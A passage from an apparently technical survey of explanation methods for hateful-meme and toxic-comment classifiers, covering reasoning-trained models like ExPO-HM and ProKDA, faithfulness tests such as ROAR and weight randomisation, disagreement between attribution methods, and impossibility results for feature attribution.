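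In *ExPO-HM* (October 2025), Mei, Sun and colleagues trained a single vision-language model to write its reasoning and then its answer. They first trained it with a policy manual that defines seven types of attack and five protected groups. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the better ones. The questions were at first about attack types and targets, and later also about whether a meme was hateful.

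Part of the reward depends on how certain the model is of its label *d* after it has written explanation *e* about meme *x*:

H(d | e, x) = −Σ p(d | e, x) log p(d | e, x)

With two labels, this entropy is 0.69 when the model gives them equal probability and 0.06 when it gives one of them 99 per cent. Training rewards low entropy when the label is right and penalises it when the label is wrong. On Hateful Memes, average entropy fell to 0.03, compared with 0.26 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and macro-F1 rose from 74.5 to 81.1.

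Low entropy is better evidence that a model is confident than that it used its stated reasons. Mei and colleagues treat it as a sign of good reasoning, but the probability depends on the meme as well as the explanation. If the photo and caption were effectively enough to make the model answer "hateful", the entropy would be just as low after the model wrote an irrelevant paragraph.

### A verdict without the explanation

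Training a model to write an explanation before its label can make the label less accurate. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same seven-billion-parameter model in two ways. It was 75.6 per cent accurate on Hateful Memes when trained only to give labels, and 72.0 per cent accurate when trained to explain and then label. They attribute the drop to interference between explaining and labelling.

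Their alternative, ProKDA, is a progressive "knowledge-to-decision" method that separates the tasks. GPT-4o receives each training meme with its correct label and target, searches Wikipedia for background, and writes what the text, the image and their combination convey. The model learns to produce this material, then learns to answer only "yes" or "no", and finally gets extra training on memes for which its answers were uncertain. Accuracy rose to 83.5 per cent.

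The model gives its verdict when prompted for only a yes or no. For the case studies, the team used a separate prompt to ask whether the meme is hateful and, if so, how its image and text convey hate. This is close to asking for reasons afterwards, although training prepared the model to explain memes. The background knowledge probably improves both answers, but the recorded verdict doesn't depend on the explanation a user would read.

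### What the marks measure

All four teams had people rate the explanations, and two also used language models to score them against human-written rationales. The teams used different rating scales and different memes, so the scores in this table aren't comparable between systems.

| System | Judge | Mark | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAuSE | Two annotators | Relatedness 2.2 out of 5 | Imitation only: 2.1 |
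| IntMeme | Three university students | Accuracy 3.2 out of 5 | None |
| ExPO-HM | GPT-4o mini | Match with human rationale 6.2 out of 10 | Before training: 5.0 |
| ExPO-HM | GPT-5 | Match with human rationale 5.0 out of 10 | Before training: 3.8 |
| ExPO-HM | Three crowdworkers per meme | Helpfulness 2.2 out of 4 | Ordinary reinforcement learning: 1.6 |
| ProKDA | GPT-4o mini | Soundness 4.2 out of 5 | Before training: 2.8 |
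| ProKDA | GPT-5 | Soundness 3.6 out of 5 | Before training: 2.0 |
| ProKDA | Three master's students | Soundness 3.7 out of 5 | Before training: 2.1 |

Rankings from language-model judges look more reliable than their scores. Five judges gave the same ExPO-HM explanations scores between 5.0 and 7.0, but all five ranked ExPO-HM above the other training methods. For ProKDA, GPT-4o mini gave higher soundness scores than GPT-5 or the students, which could reflect a bias towards text that resembles GPT-4o's. However, it also gave the untrained model higher scores than they did, and its scores showed the smallest improvement.

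These marks measure plausibility, however consistent they are. The ExPO-HM judge receives a human rationale, the model's explanation and its label, and rates how well the explanation matches the rationale. Suppose two classifiers flag the skunk post and both produce the sentence "This compares immigrants to a skunk". One combined the photo and caption, while the other ignored the photo and reacted to the word "immigrant". The judge would have to give both explanations the same mark. ProKDA's judge also rates persuasiveness, but an unfaithful explanation can be very persuasive.

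The marks also partly measure detection. The human rationales cover only hateful memes, and one version of the ExPO-HM judge's prompt caps the mark at 2 if the model classified the meme as harmless. A model can therefore raise its average explanation mark by getting more labels right. Mei and colleagues also had people check whether each verdict followed from its explanation, and ExPO-HM passed every time. That rules out contradictions between the two, but a rationalisation can also be consistent with the verdict.

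### Rules, targets and cultural references

A heatmap can highlight "immigrant" and the skunk, but it can't show which rule the post breaks. A sentence can state the rule, and ExPO-HM's policy manual has a suitable one, "dehumanizing", which covers presenting a group as subhuman. A sentence can also identify the target, but only as exactly as the policy defines it. The manual's protected groups are religion, race, sex, nationality and disability, so the model would have to put immigrants under nationality or miss the target. The original Hateful Memes definition has a longer list that includes immigration status.

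Naming the rule and the target also makes those parts of the explanation easy to mark as right or wrong. ExPO-HM scored 75.6 out of 100 on attack types and 77.2 on targets (both micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all categories). It makes too many errors for a platform to copy its answers into notices unchecked.

Cultural references are harder to explain. A heatmap might highlight "6 million" in the antisemitic meme, but only words can explain the allusion to the Holocaust, and CAuSE's explanation missed it. ProKDA is trained on background knowledge to help with such cases, but it still missed a meme in which people with intellectual disabilities make "vegetable soup", where the insult depends on a derogatory use of "vegetable".

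### Testing a stated reason

A sentence that gives a reason for a verdict can be tested by changing the thing it names and checking whether the verdict changes. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give an example with LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model. The model classified a meme as offensive and generated an explanation that a particular change to the image would make it inoffensive. With that change, the model still classified the meme as offensive, so the explanation was plausible but wrong about what would change the classification. This example involves one meme and an older model, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

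The same test would work on the skunk post. If a model writes that it flagged the post for attacking immigrants, a tester could replace "immigrant neighbours" with "gym socks" and measure the change in log-odds. For a system such as ExPO-HM, the tester could also keep the meme unchanged and replace the written reasoning with an argument that the post is harmless. If the probability of "hateful" barely changes, the model was not relying on what it wrote.

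## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A tester can also check a heatmap or highlighted words by changing the parts of the post they mark and scoring the post again. Several faithfulness tests do this, while others change the model's weights or training data.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester measures | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the highlighted parts | Fall in the score | The model needed those parts |
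| Sufficiency | Removes everything else | Fall in the score | Those parts are nearly enough alone |
| Deletion curve | Removes parts in order, most important first | How fast the score falls | Influential parts come early in the ranking |
| Insertion curve | Adds parts to a blank input in the same order | How fast the score rises | The top few parts are nearly enough alone |
| ROAR | Removes top-ranked parts from the training images and trains a new model | Fall in accuracy | Those parts held information missing from the rest |
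| Weight randomisation | Replaces learned weights with random ones | How much the map changes | The map depends on what the model learned |
| Planted shortcut | Adds a shortcut to the training data | Whether the explanation reveals it | The method can find shortcuts of that kind |

### Two removals from one post

Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.90 probability of being hateful, and an attribution highlights three words in the caption. The post scores 0.30 without those words and 0.85 with only those words.

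comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. Both results are good here, because the score drops sharply without the three words and barely changes when only those words remain.

Testers need to compare methods at the same number of highlighted words. Otherwise, a method could highlight the whole caption and get a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and usually a high comprehensiveness score, while being useless to a reader.

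A poor result on one measure doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. In the caption where any two of four insults bring the score to its maximum, highlighting two insults gives a sufficiency of 0. Comprehensiveness is also 0, because the other two insults keep the score at its maximum. For the skunk post, with roses and a friendly caption as replacements, both measures are high, because the score falls sharply whether the tester removes the skunk or keeps only the skunk. Low values on both measures therefore suggest repeated evidence, and high values on both suggest evidence that raises the score only in combination.

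### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve also tests the order of the parts. Suppose that removing the three words one at a time takes the score from 0.90 to 0.60, then 0.35, then 0.30. A common summary, the area over the perturbation curve, adds up the drops from the original score over L steps:

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the post after *k* removals. The drops are 0.30, 0.55 and 0.60, so the result is 1.45/4, or about 0.36. Removing the least influential word first would end at the same score of 0.30 but give a lower result.

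Testers can also remove the least important parts first, in which case the classifier's score should stay high for as long as possible. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) subtracts the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first curve, so a larger difference is better. On a large set of everyday photos, with 196 patches blanked one by one, the difference was 0.27 for attention rollout, 0.34 for LRP, 0.37 for an earlier method called AGCAM, and 0.38 for the paper's own method, BiCAM. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM came entirely from the least-important-first curve, since AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first.

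In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found much larger disagreements. They tested four attribution methods on a convolutional network and 10,000 small photos. They also included an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. When they removed the most important pixels first, input times gradient did best with the average colour as filler, but SHAP did best with random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector and a relative of LRP did best, and input times gradient did worst.

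An edge detector doesn't use the network, so it can't explain the network faithfully. Tomsett and colleagues explain its success on this test by the low values it gives to large areas of even colour, since blanking those areas removes little information. A high score can therefore reflect the layout of the photo more than how the model works.

The rankings also varied from photo to photo. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means chance, agreement never exceeded 0.48, or 0.37 when the edge detector was left out. The method with the best average may therefore be a poor choice for the post a user is appealing about. The experiment covered only one network, so it shows that these measures can be unreliable but not how often they are.

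### Removing and retraining

Removal tests make the model score inputs unlike its training data, a problem that Hase and colleagues raised. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to address this problem. The tester makes a map for every training image, blanks the most important pixels, and trains a new network with the same design and starting weights on the altered images. If accuracy falls a lot, the blanked pixels held information that the network couldn't get elsewhere. Unfamiliar inputs are a much less likely cause of the fall, because the new network was trained on images with blanked pixels.

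A faithful map can still fail a test that blanks the highlighted areas, retrains the network and checks whether accuracy falls. Suppose a classifier recognises synthetic images by a watermark, and its maps correctly highlight the watermark. After the tester blanks it, the new network may learn to recognise the same images by their odd lighting and lose no accuracy. The blanked area can also reveal the class, because blanking out a skunk can leave its outline visible.

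ROAR compares methods over a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation of a single removal. It also takes a lot of computation, as Tomsett and colleagues point out.

### Randomising the weights

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo et al. (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. At each stage, they compared the new map with the original.

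The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, while those from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

With Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the pattern of positive and negative values, which a heatmap without signs doesn't show, broke down almost immediately, and its rank correlation with the original fell to about zero.

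Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so they could only memorise their training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which looks like a sensible explanation even though the network had learned nothing useful about digits. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test on images, every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the random weights.

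Passing the test is easy, though. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that random noise gets close to the best possible mark. Testers often compare maps A and B with the structural similarity index, or SSIM:

SSIM = [(2μAμB + C₁) / (μA² + μB² + C₁)] × [(2σAB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)]

For each patch, μ is the average of a map's values, σ² is their variance, σAB is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance near zero, which brings the second factor and the whole index close to zero. The test treats low similarity as good, so it favours methods that produce noisy maps, as gradient methods do.

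Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers' weights are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so the lake should be dark in the maps from before and after randomization. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP had done badly with random weights, but they clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test with blurred patches.

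The result of a test also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that the usual test photos contain one central object, which a saliency map might highlight whether the network is trained or random. They made pairs of photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photos when the network had random weights but only the espresso after training, so it passed on this task. Their evidence consists of example maps, not measurements, but the concern applies to memes, which often have a prominent figure and large lettering that almost any method would highlight.

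A newer version of the test measures how much more complex the map becomes when the weights are random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula:

(complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

A rise in complexity from 4 to 6 gives a score of 0.5. A method that always produces noise scores about zero because its maps are equally complex in both cases. This version therefore avoids the worst flaw of the original test. The original is still useful for rejecting a method whose map stays the same on a task where it clearly ought to change, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

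### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A tester who plants a shortcut knows what a correct explanation should show. The tests of Counterfactual Modality Attribution used corner marks and "Site:" lines this way. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would also reveal a shortcut to someone who wasn't looking for it.

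Researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos, after adding a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital's initials, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the network's answer switched to the class whose training images had carried it. They called a network a "spurious model" if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and a "normal model" if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and class.

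The team tested four attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They also tested concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blur. When a hand X-ray contained the initials, maps from spurious models were fairly close to an ideal map that highlighted only the initials (SSIM 0.65 to 0.81). But maps from normal models, which didn't rely on the initials, also resembled the ideal map (0.46 to 0.61). On dog photos, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). A bright spot over a watermark is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on the watermark.

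A shortcut is harder to find when the user doesn't suspect it, because an attribution can highlight only what is in the input. The user has no reason to pick images that contain the shortcut or to ask about the class it signals. For example, a classifier that relies on one news agency's watermark could produce sensible heatmaps on every photo without it. A blurred background is even harder to detect as a shortcut, because a heatmap over it looks the same whether the model used the scenery or the blur.

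To imitate this situation, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from spurious and normal models on images without the signal. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal. But on their own scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. The stronger argument for their conclusion is that a user has no normal model for comparison, and would have to infer from a slightly odd map that something absent from the image had caused it.

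They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
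|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated the spurious model a point lower than people who saw none. The explanations made them more cautious, but their median rating was 3, which is not a rejection. Only concept activation combined with a warning brought the median below 3.

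All of this evidence comes from images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text by Bastings and colleagues (2021), in which a method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on that task.

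### Overlap with what people mark

Li and colleagues scored TAM by how closely its maps overlapped outlines drawn by people, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A person would outline the skunk in the example post, and a map over the skunk would match that outline perfectly even if the classifier had used only the caption. The test can also give a faithful map a low score, for example when a classifier recognises boats by the water around them and the map therefore highlights the water.

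Overlap is better evidence when the tester has made sure that only one region could have produced the answer, as with a planted shortcut or the espresso and the baboon.

Overlap scores can also be too generous. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used the Pointing Game, which counts a hit when the brightest point of the map falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three networks, but the objects were so large that a random point scored 0.61. When the team measured how much of the map lay within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the same networks, meaning that 40% to 49% of the map lay outside the object.

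### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, seven of them vision transformers or related designs, using 1,000 photos. Eleven methods worked on all eight networks. The table gives the method with the best average rank on each test. The RISE method covers random parts of a photo many times and averages the visible areas, weighted by the model's score.

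| Test | Best average rank | Did the methods differ reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | SmoothGrad | Yes |
| Stability when the photo changes slightly | RISE | Yes |
| Concentration of the map in a small area | LIME | Yes, partly because some maps are coarser |
| Faithfulness Estimate | None established | Unclear (p = 0.055 after correction) |
| Faithfulness Correlation | None established | No (p = 0.57) |

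The tests do not rank methods consistently. LIME had the most concentrated maps but was significantly less stable than RISE, whose maps were among the least concentrated. A single test also gave different rankings for different networks. On the Pointing Game, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on a convolutional network to 0.55, below the random score, on a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation.

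The two tests meant to measure faithfulness were the least informative. Faithfulness Correlation removes sets of pixels and checks whether the network's score falls further when the removed pixels have larger attributions. Every method's average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09 on every network, while the typical variation between photos was more than 0.2. *HiLRP* (2026) also found the measure uninformative on recent networks and gives their robustness as the reason, since hiding an important region hardly changes the network's score.

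The test settings may be another cause. Nishankar and colleagues removed 224 of each photo's 50,176 pixels at a time, about 0.4 per cent, and they limit their conclusion to that configuration. The BiCAM experiment, which blanked whole patches until none remained, did find significant differences between methods. A tester who gets a result near zero should try removing more of the image before concluding that all the maps are equally good or bad.

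*HiLRP* replaces Faithfulness Correlation with two criteria: agreement with Shapley values, and conservation, which requires the attributions to sum to the correct total. Conservation is a weak substitute because, as Tomsett and colleagues note, a map that gives every pixel the same value can satisfy it. Agreement with Shapley values is more demanding, but those values depend on the reference input.

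The maps with the best faithfulness scores might not be the most helpful, even if the scores are consistent. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third removal-based measure all poorly predicted how useful attribution methods were in practice.

Most recent comparisons for image–text models come from papers that introduce their own methods, and their tests can give very different impressions of the same method. MM-SHAP scored more than half as high as the best method in Qin and colleagues' removal test, yet it usually attributed the output of Hasić and colleagues' image classifier to the wrong modality. The models and tasks differed, but a respectable removal score did not guarantee that MM-SHAP could identify the modality a classifier relied on.

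Agarwal proposes two further requirements for these models. An explanation should capture what the modalities contribute together, and it should change little when either one changes slightly. A platform could test the first by planting a shortcut in a copy of its meme classifier that works only when a particular mark in the photo appears with a particular word in the caption. A method would fail if it highlighted the mark and the word without showing that they worked only together.

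## Why attribution methods disagree, and what they cannot show

A developer who runs two attribution methods on one flagged comment may get two different explanations, and faithfulness tests often don't settle which to believe. For example, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa, a small transformer, to recognise toxic comments from news websites, then explained its decisions with SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

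The RoBERTa classifier was 94 per cent accurate on 4,000 test comments, but only 316 of those were toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been 92 per cent accurate. RoBERTa flagged 314 comments, 118 of them wrongly, and missed 120 toxic ones.

Dhara and Sheth report that SHAP concentrated its scores on insults and other charged words, while Integrated Gradients spread them more widely. They present one false positive, a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses", as a case of single words driving the flag. That is plausible, but they selected only a few cases, and their detailed examples show the two methods on different comments. The SHAP examples are short comments that the model flagged, whereas the Integrated Gradients example is a comment that the model passed with 99.7 per cent confidence, with top tokens including "away",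 "war" and "to". A comment without insults might well produce spread-out scores under either method.

### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare attribution values, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether their attributions were positive or negative.

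The team based six measures on these habits. Suppose two methods explain the skunk post's caption. Method A ranks "immigrant" first, "smell" second and "love" third, with "immigrant" and "smell" raising the score and "love" lowering it. Method B ranks "immigrant" first, "love" second and "smell" third, with all three raising the score.

| Measure | What it compares | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top words on both lists | 3/3 |
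| Rank agreement | Top words in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Top words on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top words with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | The two orders, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of words in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to a recurrent network that sorted news sentences by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement, which counts only words in the same position on both lists, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. These low scores overstate the disagreement, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word down a place, so two methods could share 10 of their 11 words and still score zero. Feature agreement, which ignores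 order, was 0.61 between the gradient and input-times-gradient methods, whereas two random choices of 11 words from 44 would average 0.25.

On photos, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each photo, while the other two methods scored single pixels, and this difference in size may explain much of the gap.

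*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for hate-speech classifiers. Attention and input times gradient agreed most, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.45, which means they put roughly 72 per cent of word pairs in the same order. LIME's agreement with the other methods was near zero or negative. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to LIME scoring whole words, while the other methods score fragments and can pick out a slur inside a compound word. They also gave LIME only 128 altered copies of each post, so sampling error may have contributed.

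### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a model that predicted a criminal-justice risk score. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the times it was shown and input times gradient 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or publication date, and another third were about which explanation better matched their intuition. In another 23 per cent, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

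Choosing between attribution maps by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. If a hate classifier relies on a place name, the map that shows this will look wrong to a moderator, who may then trust a less faithful map.

The paper's most quoted figure comes from 14 people who had encountered disagreements between attribution methods at work. Twelve of them (86 per cent) described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving the disagreements. The other two proposed measuring faithfulness.

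### Different methods answer different questions

Disagreement doesn't have to mean that a method is wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a simple formula *g* to the model *f* around an input x₀:

g* = argmin over g of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, ℓ measures how badly the formula matches the model after that change, and E is the average over changes. All eight methods use a linear formula, but they differ in how they change the input and how they measure the error.

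| Method | Changes the formula has to fit |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | Noise of a chosen size |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling the whole input anywhere between zero and full strength |
| Input times gradient | Scaling the whole input to just below full strength |
| LIME | Removing parts, with more weight on nearly complete copies |
| KernelSHAP | Removing parts, with Shapley weights |
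| Occlusion | Switching single parts on or off |

The eighth method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of removing parts. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation don't fit the scheme.

For the one-input network whose score stops rising at x = 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, while Integrated Gradients gives 1. Both are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change in x and Integrated Gradients describes the effect of the whole change from 0 to 2. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Unless the model is itself linear, however well a linear explanation fits one set of changes, its largest error on some other set is at least as big as that of the best single linear formula for all inputs.

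The methods can disagree even on a linear model. If F = Σwᵢxᵢ, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weight wᵢ, while Integrated Gradients, input times gradient and the removal methods return wᵢxᵢ. Krishna and colleagues found the same split on tabular data. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Some of the disagreement in their study therefore comes from methods measuring different quantities, and isn't evidence that the model is hard to explain.

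The results of faithfulness tests also depend on how the test changes the input. Han and colleagues tested explanations of a network that predicts life expectancy. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise to features, and the other methods did best when it set features to zero.

They recommend choosing a method by the kind of input. For parts that are either present or absent, such as words a user might delete, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. None of the eight methods suits a choice among many alternatives, such as which word to write instead of "immigrant".

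This reply accounts for much of the disagreement, but an explanation can still be a poor answer to the question it is meant to answer. An attribution that gives each word one number can't show how "not" changes the effect of "stupid". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such attributions can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the skunk post, such a group might contain the skunk and the word "smell".

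Sarpong and Commey go further than Han and colleagues. They argue that "which of two explanations is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. They want researchers to publish those choices with the map. The choice of reference input should be published too, since replacing roses with a grey rectangle was enough to remove the skunk post's interaction.

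### Agreement proves less than it seems to

A developer might decide to trust an explanation only when two methods agree. *CALM* (2026) found considerable overlap between SHAP and LIME on a model that detects stereotypes. Both gave high scores to words such as "terrorist" and "sexist". But the paper averaged each word's scores over the test set, which can hide disagreements about single posts.

Two attribution methods can also agree when the classifier relies on a shortcut. *Ben-Misandry* (2026) trained a classifier to detect hatred of men in Bengali comments that GPT-4.1 had written, and SHAP and LIME picked out the same top words. The paper warns that the classifier may be relying on GPT-4.1's phrasing habits, and that only tests on real comments could show whether it is. The agreement may well show that the classifier used those words, but not that they are valid reasons for labelling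 a comment as hateful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would reduce some confusion for users, but agreement produced by training is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Models that make the same predictions can also have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found this by applying SHAP to different kinds of model. A platform that replaces its classifier could therefore remove the same post with the same confidence but give the user a different explanation.

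### What a complete attribution leaves open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can safely infer from an attribution about how the model would respond to a changed input. Their theorem, which PNAS published in 2024, covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is measured from the average score across references if there are several. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

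Suppose a model's score depends on the strength of a watermark, which is 2 in the photo and 0 in the reference input. The table gives the scores of four such models.

| Watermark strength | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 (the photo) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

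With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the photo's score minus the reference score. The attribution is 1 for models A, B and C, but making the watermark slightly stronger raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Model D responds exactly as A does to watermark strengths between 1.5 and 2.5, but its attribution is zero. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect on the score.

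The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The reference input lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Here the user asks about strengths from 1.5 to 2.5, and the reference is 0.
2. The model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because it lets the proof treat one feature as if it were alone.

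Now suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide whether the score is rising or falling. Call the rule's success rate on the least favourable rising model its specificity, and its success rate on the least favourable falling model its sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

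The theorem is about how little a user can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which isn't quite right, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity.

The result is also about the worst case. If training rarely produces models like B and D, attributions could still be informative in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against relying on this. In a simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether a feature should go up or down to raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close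 to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was comparable to guessing on images.

The image experiments tested changes to single pixels, each by up to a tenth of its range. They are weaker evidence about regions as large as the skunk, which matter more to users because people don't appeal a removal over one pixel.

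The theorem doesn't cover sufficiently small changes to a feature or changes that go all the way to the reference. For such a small change, the gradient reliably shows whether the model is sensitive to the feature, but replacing a word or a photo is not a small change. The attribution in the table correctly gives the effect of removing the watermark completely, which is a change all the way to the reference. With several features, Shapley values can get even this kind of effect wrong, as they did for "not stupid".

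### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to define the question precisely, then run the model on the changed inputs. Suppose a tester wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the score by at least ε, or has no effect. If the score can't change by more than L for each unit of the feature, *n* random changes will reveal the effect with a probability of

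1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92 per cent chance of finding the effect, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features tested together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give an over 90 per cent chance of finding the effect for ten pixels under a watermark.

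Few platforms would run 20,000 queries on one post, but many questions about a post are narrower and need far fewer. A user who wants to know whether the skunk post's caption would be acceptable beside a photo of roses needs one query. An attribution is still useful for choosing which changes to try.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach similarly pessimistic conclusions about other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. Complexity here is a standard measure of how flexibly a set of functions can fit random labels. By this definition, gradients and counterfactual edits are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unrestricted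 depth. Explanations become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple or changes slowly, or if the developer assures the user that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, users can't deduce anything tangible from current explanations. This is too strong for counterfactual edits. If replacing the skunk with roses changes the decision, the user has learned something true and useful about that edit. But the user can't assume that other flowers, or the same roses with another caption, would have the same effect.

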